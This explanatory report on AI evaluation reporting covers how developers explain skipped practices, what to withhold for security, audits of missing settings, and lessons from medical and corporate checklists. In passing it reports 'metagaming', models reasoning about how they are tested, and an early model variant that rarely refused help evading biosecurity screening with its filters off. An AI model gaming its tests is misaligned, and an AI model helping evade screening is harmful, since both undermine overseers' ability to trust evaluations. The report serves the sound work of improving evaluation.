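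The advice to give a reason for a departure comes from the NeurIPS checklist and Audit Cards. The advice on timing and substitutes comes from McCaslin and colleagues, who want developers to state whether they set their score thresholds before or after the test, and to offer another point of comparison if they have no human baseline. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators who refine a test to record how each change affected the results. The recommendation for an outside check follows Barnett and Thiergart.

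Naming the practice and the results keeps the statement specific. McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague questions in STREAM because developers can satisfy them with empty answers. For example, they preferred asking about the question writers' experience to asking how a developer built its test. Similarly, a developer should replace "some evaluations used fewer runs" with "the two cyber tests used three runs instead of ten".

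The effect on the conclusion is the hardest part to write, but evaluators can sometimes calculate a range. Suppose 12 of the 100 biology questions had timed out, and the company counted them as wrong instead of asking them again. With $x$ correct answers, $k$ questions that timed out and $n$ questions in all, the score after repeating those 12 would satisfy

$$\frac{x}{n}\le\text{score}\le\frac{x+k}{n},$$

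if the other answers stayed the same. That gives 62 to 74 percent, and the top of the range is above the experts' average of 70. When evaluators have no basis for a range, they should give the direction and admit that they don't know the size.

A developer can report that nobody checked, which is more informative than "reviewed internally". If somebody did check, readers need to know what that person saw and whether the developer paid for the work.

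### Weak and adequate explanations

The following statements and their details are invented. In the first case, a company gave its model one attempt at a very long task and reported no confidence interval. A weak explanation would be:

> We do not report a confidence interval because the test was too expensive to repeat.

An adequate one would be:

> We give a confidence interval for every test except the 30-hour software task. Each attempt at that task costs $40,000, so we decided before we started to make only one. The model stopped at step 17 of 24. We also ran a two-hour version ten times, and the model completed it four times (95 percent interval: 17 to 69 percent). A second attempt at the long task might have gone further, so our result may understate the model's ability by an amount we can't estimate. We do not claim that the model is unable to finish the task. An outside evaluator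 read the log and our computing bills and found no other attempts.

The weak version omits which test it refers to and how many attempts the company made, so the company could have made five and published the one it liked. The computing bills matter because the log of one attempt can't rule out others.

In the second case, the biology company had no advance plan. The agreed floor doesn't require an explanation for this, but the company can volunteer one. A weak explanation would be:

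> Pre-registration was not practical on our release schedule.

An adequate one would be:

> We did not deposit a plan for the biology test. We built the test to track progress during training, and decided to use it for the release decision after seeing the scores of two earlier versions of the model but before testing the final one. In place of a plan, we report every analysis we ran on the final model: three prompts, each scored once with refusals counted as wrong and once with refusals left out. The six scores range from 58 to 71 percent, and our main figure is 62. Our choice of analysis could therefore have lowered the main figure by up to nine points. Because one of the scores is above the experts' 70, we do not claim that the model is below expert level. Nobody outside the company has checked that this list is complete.

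This explanation makes the company look worse than the weak one does, which is a reason to believe it. Readers can also see that they still have to trust the company that there was no seventh analysis.

The third case is the intrusion team, which kept back most of its replication package. A weak explanation would be:

> We cannot share our materials for security reasons.

An adequate one would be:

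> We are withholding eight of the ten networks and the full logs behind the 30 percent completion rate, because the logs contain working attacks and we want to reuse the networks. We decided this before the first run. We have published the scoring code, the other two networks and a table of all 50 runs. Withholding these files does not change the score, but it prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the hidden networks are. The model completed 4 of 10 runs on the public networks and 11 of 40 on the hidden ones. We paid a second evaluator to repeat ten runs on the hidden networks, and the model completed three.

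The weak version treats all the materials as equally dangerous. When the team has to name each one, it can see that the scoring code and the table of runs would be little use to an attacker. The team also has different reasons for withholding the networks and the attack logs. It can release the networks when it retires them, but the logs may stay dangerous for longer.

### Withholding for security or to protect a test

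Canada's innovation department (ISED) recommends maximum transparency by default, with selective disclosure. It would let evaluators withhold dangerous datasets, successful attacks on safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data. Evaluators should still disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (with statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest.

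Selective disclosure, in which a developer withholds material because it is hazardous, is easy to confuse with selective reporting, in which a developer publishes only the results it likes. Evaluators can test their own motives by asking whether they would withhold the same file if the score had gone the other way. They can make their answer credible to others by deciding what to withhold before they see any scores, as the intrusion team did.

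ISED also varies the amount of detail with the audience.

| Audience | What it can receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, without details that would help an attacker |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | More sensitive material, under suitable controls |
| The developer of the tested model | Detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix |

The developer's place in this table depends on why the information is secret. If a red team finds a way past the safeguards, it should give the full method to the developer but not to the public. But if an outside evaluator wants to keep its questions out of training data, it most needs to withhold them from the developer.

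Under ISED, evaluators who withhold a dataset should describe how they created and validated it, and share metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For the biology test, the company could publish the number of questions on each laboratory skill, the qualifications of the people who wrote them, and two harmless questions in the same style. Synthetic examples can mislead if they are easier than the real ones, so the company should say how their difficulty compares.

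A developer can also redact parts of a test question. In a fictional example from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer removes the name of a pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps from a question and its answer. It gives the approximate length of the removed passages and says that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and has a typical level of detail, so readers learn how demanding the test is without getting a protocol.

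Protecting a test from contamination requires a large private set. According to ISED, a small one isn't enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training data. Comparing scores on the private and published questions can also reveal contamination. Suppose a model scores 78 percent on 200 published questions and 61 percent on 200 private ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so if the two sets are equally hard, the model has probably learned from the published questions or from close copies. The evaluator should report both scores, since an average of about 70 would hide the gap.

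A developer can make up for some of the lost openness by disclosing details confidentially to a third party. Under STREAM, a developer that omits sensitive details loses no credit if its report confirms that it gave those specific details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides an attestation about them. A statement such as "We shared further information with a government institute" is not specific enough, because it shows only that the company sent something. In a useful attestation, the institute would state, for example, that it read all 100 questions, considered 85 of them relevant to the stated threat, and recomputed the score from the model's answers.

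This route works only if the third party has the time and expertise to read what it receives. Developers could also overuse it by calling almost any detail of their elicitation proprietary. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that developers wouldn't have to reveal proprietary methods, while ISED's examples concern only misuse and the validity of the test. The developer should state whether its reason is security, protection of the test or commercial interest, because readers may reasonably expect more outside checking when the reason is commercial.

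### When should the claim itself change?

A footnote is enough if the omitted step could not plausibly have reversed the claim. If it could have, the developer should make a weaker claim. The reason for the omission doesn't affect this, because a company that couldn't afford to test a second prompt knows as little about its model's best performance as one that chose not to.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* applies this kind of reasoning to biological tests. NTI, a security nonprofit, is convening the group with Concordia AI to bring together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI says that a low score can help rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators elicited it adequately. Otherwise, the test may have missed a capability that the model has. NTI also distinguishes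 the claims that different kinds of evaluation can support, which helps to show how much of a claim still holds after an omission.

| Omission | Claim it undermines | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only one prompt, and no tools | The model can't do this | The model didn't do it with this prompt and no tools |
| No test without the safeguards | The model lacks the capability | The safeguards blocked these requests |
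| New model tested at "high" reasoning effort, old model at "max" | The new model is less capable | Each model got this score at its own setting |
| No public replication package, but another evaluator repeated the test | None | The original claim, with a note |

An omission that doesn't affect one claim can invalidate another. The intrusion team stopped nine runs when the budget ran out. More computing could only have raised the completion rate, which was already above the 25 percent threshold, so the conclusion holds and a note about the budget is enough. If the biology company had stopped runs for the same reason, a larger budget might have raised its model's score from 62 percent to the experts' level, so the company could not claim that the model was below that level.

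Several small gaps can also add up. Suppose the biology company explains three omissions, each of which could have lowered the score by up to three points. Any one of them alone leaves the model at 65 percent or less, below the experts' 70, and three separate footnotes would each say truthfully that the omission doesn't affect the conclusion. If the effects add, however, the score could have been 71. The developer should therefore assess its departures together. With a score $s$, a threshold $T$ and possible understatements $d_1,\dots,d_m$, the claim that the model is below the threshold is safe from these omissions only if

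$$s+d_1+\dots+d_m<T .$$

This rule is cautious because the effects are unlikely to all reach their maximum at once. A developer that finds it too strict can run the test again with all three omissions corrected. The ranges should be based on evidence, such as a small trial with several prompts, because otherwise somebody could always imagine a further omission with a large effect, and no claim would survive. Where there is no such evidence, the developer should limit the claim to the observed result.

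The release decision also has to reflect the weaker claim. The biology company's rule requires extra safeguards for a model at or above expert level, and its managers may read "we cannot show that the model is below expert level" as permission to release the model without those safeguards. The company should write down in advance whether the safeguards are required when the test is inconclusive. For a dangerous capability, the safer default is to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

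The wording of the main claim matters even more for readers outside the company. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time or technical background and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. They are unlikely to see a limitation that appears only in a footnote late in a long report, so the developer should state it in the same sentence as the result.

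## How do developers report their evaluations now?

Developers almost always publish an evaluation's score, but they often leave out what a reader would need to repeat or interpret it. The broadest evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who used the Evaluation Cards format to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, through common testing software, public leaderboards and direct contributions. English-language benchmarks and frontier models are overrepresented, so the audit describes the best-known part of the field better than the rest.

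### Scores without settings

In the audit, 48,698 of 50,461 results (96.5 percent) lacked at least one basic setting. Each result was one combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric, such as one model's accuracy on the algebra questions in a mathematics benchmark. Reuel and colleagues checked whether the record for each result gave the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits.

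A result fails this check if any field is blank, and most had more than one blank. The output limit was missing from 95.6 percent of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9 percent, so at least 89.5 percent lacked both. Even a result that passes may not be repeatable, because the check doesn't cover details such as the random seed and the hardware.

A blank in the database also doesn't prove that the developer kept the setting secret. The developer may have given the temperature in an appendix to its model report, while the leaderboard that supplied the data listed only the score. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is probably right, but those sources may not include such an appendix. The plan and the limits were missing from every agent benchmark result, so the sources probably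 had no place for this information, even if evaluators had reported it elsewhere. Someone could estimate how often missing information was published elsewhere by checking a random sample of 200 blanks against the original documents by hand.

The audit also compared developers' records with third parties' for 180 model-benchmark pairs where both had reported results. The third parties' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, developers can't explain the gap by saying that their tests were harder to document. Part of the gap could come from testing software that saves its settings automatically, if third parties' results more often enter the database through such software.

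Reuel and colleagues calculated how much of a 28-field form they could fill in for each benchmark. The fields included the benchmark's goals, its construct and its known limitations. The median was 10.7 percent, equivalent to three complete fields. The fields for the score and the type of score were always full.

Much of the other information came from an automated tool that summarizes benchmarks from their papers and code repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching summary, so the median benchmark very likely had none, and it could have a 20-page paper that the tool never processed. The 10.7 percent shows how little a user of this database would find, but it probably understates what benchmark developers have published. The field for whether somebody still maintains the benchmark was empty in every case, but it depends on developers volunteering the information to a new platform,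 so the gap is not evidence that they refused.

Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party, which could be an independent leaderboard rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of the pairs on agent benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure may not hold for private tests of dangerous capabilities, which outsiders usually can't run.

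The 98.2 percent does mean that readers can rarely compare a score with a second one. In the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5 percent threshold in 94 (51.9 percent).

Some of those differences are due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Suppose two organisations each give a model the same 100 questions, and it has a 62 percent chance of answering any of them correctly. Their scores would differ by more than five points about 42 percent of the time, even with identical settings. Chance probably explains much less of the real disagreement, because most benchmarks have more questions and models consistently get many of them right or wrong. Nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance without knowing the settings.

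### Three model reports against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) closely read three model reports published between April and June 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark with STREAM, the reporting standard for such tests. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or had included too little information for a useful comparison.

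For each criterion, a test received full credit, partial credit for meeting the stated minimum, or nothing. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives (a test with human graders doesn't need to describe an automated one), so Reed and colleagues counted 23. Two of the three researchers usually judged each test separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

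| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Four LAB-Bench tests (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best result on any test | 5 of 19 |
| Best practice in any of the three | All tests | 16 of 23 |

The last row covers the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find out what went wrong in laboratory work. All three developers used versions of it. Google DeepMind reported labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no labelled intervals. Each could have reported both by using methods the others already used.

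No report met the other seven criteria. The missing items included an example question, a full description of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain how it would combine the results, so readers can't tell whether it would consider a model dangerous if the model passed the threshold on three tests out of five. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask it only to publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk.

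These scores don't show that the developers broke a rule, because STREAM didn't exist when they wrote the reports. The reports were also likely to score badly, because McCaslin and colleagues based the criteria partly on shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, and all three scorers had helped write the standard. Still, readers can check for themselves whether the o3 report includes an example question, and several of the gaps had consequences.

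Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Those results are much more worrying, but the model's lead on the virology test is partly an artefact, because the human scores came from a harder version than the one the model took.

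The difference between those two versions also affected OpenAI's results. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on the virology test, in a format with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a format in which the model must pick out every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio's recommendation came later, so this wasn't concealment. But a warning that the easier format might not separate strong models would have stopped readers from concluding that o3 was no better than o1.

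The Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic's description didn't make clear whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning, which matter very differently to an attacker. A sample question with the dangerous parts removed would have clarified this. The test was also too small to give precise scores. If the 33 questions are independent, a score near 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 33 to 67 percent.

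Reed and colleagues, who posted their scoring on arXiv, recommended repeating the comparison for later models. No later scoring of this kind seems to have appeared there.

### The opening pages of some 2026 reports

It's unclear whether reporting has improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, in which the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index had fallen from 58 to 40. Both could be true, since the Transparency Index covers much more than evaluations. Model reports are certainly long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 of them, gives the length of the report for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 28,000 words.

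The summaries, contents lists and change logs of a few 2026 reports give some idea of current practice. These parts matter because many policymakers read only them. However, the reports are too few for a survey, and their full chapters may contain more.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats uncertainty unevenly in its executive summary. It reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on election integrity, "but within the margin of error". In the same paragraph, it reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests, but doesn't mention whether that drop is also within the margin of error.

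The summary also includes some decision thresholds. On AI research, Anthropic reports that it has measured no "sustained" doubling of its development speed that it could attribute to AI. Readers can tell roughly what result would have mattered, but they would still need to know how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained, and how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computing power.

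On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relies on comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. It had judged that weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 disqualified that model from the "CB-2" level, which concerns help with novel weapons. Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses". This comparison has some of the benefit of an advance plan, because Anthropic didn't pick the weaknesses to suit Opus 5.5. But "several" leaves unclear whether Opus 5.5 had overcome the others, and how many it would have to overcome before Anthropic changed its conclusion.

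Anthropic also gives some details of elicitation. It tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that apply to customers, and for simulated influence campaigns it used a variant with reduced safety training. Readers can therefore tell that the influence result reflects ability more than willingness. The summary also includes an unfavorable result, that Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

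OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates, in its contents list, the evaluations used to assess each capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can see which biological tests bore on the threshold and which only provide background. Other developers could copy this practice. It would be more convincing if the card said when OpenAI sorted the tests, because a developer that sorts them after seeing the scores could reclassify an unwelcome result as informational.

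OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on its previous flagship model, already had separate sections for alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. It also had a section on "metagaming", which is a model's reasoning about how somebody is testing or scoring it. The intrusion team could check for this only by searching the model's notes.

### Corrections, good and poor

The change logs show how developers explain a problem once they have decided to disclose it. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published a list of corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models. One entry concerns Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business:

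> Corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 performed best

The entry goes on to give the old value ("max effort"), the new value ("high effort") and the section. Anyone who had used the old value knows exactly what to change. Another entry in the same list is much less useful:

> Corrected a minor error in our description of the results

This entry gives the figure's number but doesn't describe the error. A reader who had relied on the description would have to find the earlier version and compare the two, or trust Anthropic that the error was minor. One more clause would have been enough to explain the error. Neither entry reports a skipped practice, but an explanation of a departure can succeed or fail in the same way.

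The same list includes a correction to several figures that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that the company releases models of this class in two forms with different safeguards. Fable is the form that blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A wrong label could therefore lead readers to attribute a score to a configuration that Anthropic hadn't tested.

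A public index and a company's internal version of it can also share a name. In April, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, from the public leaderboard. OpenAI seems to have its own version, since Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". Readers shouldn't compare scores from the two companies' versions unless somebody has shown that the scales match.

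Third-party reports can be clearer about such details. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) opens with the configurations tested and the dates of access. SecureBio first received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report 15 business days later, on 13 November. It had four business days for GPT-6 Astra, and 20 are often necessary according to AEF-1. SecureBio received the versions OpenAI was considering for launch only on 6 November, so it had six business days for them.

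Refusal rates depended heavily on the configuration tested. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. All variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. If OpenAI had published only the final refusal rate, the figure would have been accurate, but readers would not have known that the model had depended on its filters a few weeks earlier. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI made the change after learning about the problem. Testing the updated variant on new, similar requests would show whether the fix extends beyond the original test.

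### How one missing setting spoils a comparison

NTI, which convenes the working group on biological evaluations, says evaluators don't always report details that change a model's score. Its example is reasoning effort, a setting in many current models that lets the user choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. A model may score differently at "high" effort than at "max".

Suppose a developer tests two models on a biology benchmark. The scores in this table are invented.

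| | Score at "high" effort (%) | Score at "max" effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 66 | 72 |
| New model | 70 | 77 |

The new model is better at both settings. But if the developer ran the old model at "max" and the new one at "high", and published the scores without the settings, readers would see a fall from 72 to 70 and might conclude that the new model is slightly less dangerous. A developer whose rule requires stronger safeguards only when a model scores higher than its predecessor would release this one without them. The comparison would still show a decline if the test had a million questions.

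The effect can be larger than this. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

Readers also can't adjust the comparison by assuming that more effort means a higher score. Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, which is why Anthropic had to correct its report. When a report omits the effort setting, readers can't tell how large the error is or even which model it favours.

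Omitting settings is especially a problem when an argument rests on a comparison with an earlier model. Part of Anthropic's case for keeping Claude Opus 5.5 below the CB-2 level is that its results "differed only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1. There is no sign that Anthropic used different effort levels for the two, but the argument works only if the settings were comparable, so they belong next to the claim. In the example above, adding "both at max effort" would be enough.

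Academic researchers are no better at reporting how they ran their evaluations. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 2.2 percent of abstracts about reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on, as did only about a fifth of full papers. Only 18.4 percent of full papers gave the date of the evaluation, which readers need because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

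### Has any developer adopted the 27 practices?

These audits and model reports don't show whether any developer has adopted the 27 agreed practices or publishes a list of its departures from them. The comparison with STREAM couldn't have shown this because it came out eight months before the practices were published, and the Evaluation Cards audit couldn't because it didn't record why fields were left empty.

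Developers had little to adopt in the summer of 2026 because the full paper with the panel's results was still in preparation. In the reports described above, Anthropic and OpenAI organise their tests of dangerous capabilities around their own risk frameworks, which set the thresholds used in release decisions.

Adoption of the 27 practices is hard to measure from a company's announcements, because a developer could follow most of them without mentioning them, or mention them and skip half. A list of the skipped practices, with a reason for each that is specific enough for an outsider to question, would be better evidence. Third-party evaluators have come closest to publishing such a list with their AEF-1 disclosures, but those cover the terms of the evaluators' work, not the 27 practices.

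Developers would need to change little to publish a list of departures. Anthropic already publishes dated corrections with its model reports, and OpenAI includes a change log with its GPT-6.2 report. Either company could add its departures there. The workload also looks manageable. None of the three reports in the 2025 comparison met any of those seven STREAM criteria, so explaining every departure would have taken 21 short entries.

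## Have checklists and duties to explain improved practice elsewhere?

A developer can explain a departure in a few sentences, but the explanation helps readers only if it is true and informative. AI evaluation is too new to provide evidence of how often explanations would be both. Medicine, corporate governance and machine-learning conferences have used checklists or duties to explain for longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

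### Medical journals that endorse a checklist

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment. A group of trialists, statisticians and journal editors published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001 and 2010. It is a minimum, like the 27 practices for AI evaluations. Authors should report, for example, how they chose the number of patients and how they kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get (allocation concealment).

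Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a Cochrane review, which is a systematic review of medical evidence. The review pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and examined 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and a total score. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more completely reported on 25 of the 27, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Among those five, the largest relative difference was for allocation concealment, which trials in endorsing journals were 81 percent more likely to describe adequately (99 percent confidence interval: 25 to 161 percent). So if 30 of every 100 trials in other journals described it adequately, about 54 of every 100 in endorsing journals would.

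None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors and more statisticians, who would improve reporting anyway. The review also counted a journal as an endorser if it merely recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and couldn't establish whether editors checked anything. Three of the five people who wrote the summary led the CONSORT group and a fourth worked for it. They had reason to hope for a good result, but cautiously concluded that endorsement may help and that reporting was still poor.

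### Two randomised experiments

Later experiments avoided the problem of comparing different journals, and their results were disappointing. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist. The journals sent authors who were revising a paper to a website, which randomly gave them either a tool for drawing a flow diagram or the same tool plus a checklist tailored to their kind of trial.

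Hopewell and colleagues analysed 197 of the 324 manuscripts in the experiment. They excluded the rest mostly because the papers did not report randomised trials. Authors with the checklist reported 51 percent of the most important items on average, and authors without it reported 47 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 10 points, which rules out the 15-point gain the researchers had hoped for but not a gain of a few points. For over a fifth of the analysed manuscripts, authors chose the wrong extra items for their type of trial or missed the right ones.

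Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, studied ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal research. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. In one group, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page on which their paper covered each item. No paper in either group met every requirement. That is a strict standard, since one missing detail counts as failure. But of the 38 sub-items assessed separately, only the reporting of animal husbandry clearly improved, from 52 to 74 percent of papers.

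The request was weak because nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers, and a paper moved on to the next stage even if its authors ignored two requests. Hair and colleagues contrast this with ten Nature journals that made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. Reporting in those journals improved relative to comparable journals. This comparison between journals is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it suggests that enforcement matters more than the checklist itself.

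Authors can also fill in a checklist wrongly. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018, of which only three came with a completed checklist. Some answers contradicted the papers, or gave "not relevant" for important information about animal welfare. Three checklists are too few to show how common this is, but an editor could have caught the contradictions by comparing each checklist with its paper.

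### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers have to name the outcomes they will measure. Under CONSORT, they may change these outcomes later if they declare the change and give a reason. This duty to explain is much like the one for deviations from a registered evaluation plan.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether trial reports declared changes to their planned outcomes. It covered all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT. The team compared each report with the trial's pre-trial protocol or registry entry, and counted declared changes as correct. The reports handled 76 percent of planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of planned secondary outcomes correctly. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Only 14 percent of all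 added outcomes were declared as required.

The team then wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 (online) |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 (online) |

Only one letter led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*. The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the reports in the study included an average of five undeclared outcomes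 each.

Editors at *Annals* objected that a planned outcome can turn out to be a bad choice. CONSORT lets trialists change outcomes for this reason, but they must still declare the change. The editors also argued that the discrepancies in one trial gave no reason to interpret its results differently. This is a fairer objection, since Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether a switched outcome altered the medical conclusion. Their figures therefore don't show that 58 trials reached the wrong answer. But readers can't judge whether a change is harmless unless trialists report it.

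The sample covers six weeks at five prestigious journals, and editors may have reacted badly to what was plainly a campaign. The coding seems reliable, because the team published all its data and critics found two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### British companies and their reasons

In 1998 Britain introduced the Combined Code, a set of rules on how listed companies should run their boards. A company could comply with each provision or explain why it didn't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tracked compliance with eight provisions, such as having different people as chairman and chief executive, at 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. Average compliance rose from 77 to 91 percent.

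The explanations were much worse. Companies gave no reason for 17 percent of their departures, although the code required one. Arcot and colleagues called a reason specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company, and general if it didn't. In a typical set of 100 cases, about 90 complied. Of the other ten, two had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one.

For example, the engineering group BBA had not named a senior independent director in 1998. It explained that three new non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle. Reuters did not follow the same provision in 1999 because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present", an explanation any company could have given in any year.

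This sorting involved some judgement, and it was generous, because Arcot and colleagues didn't ask whether a specific reason made business sense. They found that returns to investors were about 5 percent a year higher at companies that complied or gave specific reasons than at companies that gave general reasons or none. After they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12 percent. Compliance alone didn't predict significantly higher returns.

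The 12 percent figure is uncertain because the calculation left out momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising) and covers less than six years. It also does not show that writing a good explanation makes a company more profitable, since well-run companies probably write better explanations and also earn more. Arcot and colleagues inferred from the gap that few investors were reading the explanations. If many had traded on them, share prices would have adjusted and most of the gap would have disappeared.

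Companies also behaved as if nobody read their explanations. Most repeated the same one each year until they complied. The supermarket chain Morrison gave little or no explanation for departing from six of the eight provisions and having no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently tolerated this while business was good. In 2004 the company issued its first profit warning in 106 years, and by the following March it had appointed its first non-executive director.

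In the journal version of their study, *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), Arcot and colleagues again pointed to problems with monitoring and enforcement. In 2015, the chairman of the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, announced that it would scrutinise companies' explanations. He said that 94 percent of companies had complied with all of the provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014 (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*).

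*From principles to prosperity the time has come to apply and explain*, an article published by the Institute of Directors, argues that high compliance can be a bad sign if companies comply only to avoid trouble. Its author, a former supporter of comply or explain who had worked at the fund manager Standard Life Investments, writes that index funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't engage with each one. A company that departs from any of the 41 provisions in the 2024 code risks criticism from people who may never read its reasons, so it has little incentive to depart even when it should. The article is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that shareholders pushed companies to comply rather than to explain better.

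### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

The evidence from machine learning is closer to AI evaluation but weaker. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes NeurIPS's use of a reproducibility checklist in 2019. In that programme, 34 percent of reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper. Papers with "yes" answers were often more likely to be accepted, but this link disappeared among papers whose reviewers had found the checklist useful. The report offers no firm explanation.

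*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found a similar pattern at conferences on language technology. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and for all but one item, a "yes" was associated with higher reproducibility ratings. These are correlations between authors' own answers and reviewers' impressions. Careful researchers probably do more of the listed things and also write better papers, so the pattern would appear even if the checklist had no effect. Testing whether a checklist makes results more reproducible would require repeating the experiments.

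*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant that authors could try before submitting to NeurIPS 2024. The assistant compared each checklist answer and justification with the paper's text and suggested improvements. All 234 papers submitted to it got a "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more, so the warnings did little to separate good papers from bad ones.

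About 70 percent of the 63 authors who completed both the before and after surveys called the assistant useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The experiment had no control group, and its participants were volunteers.

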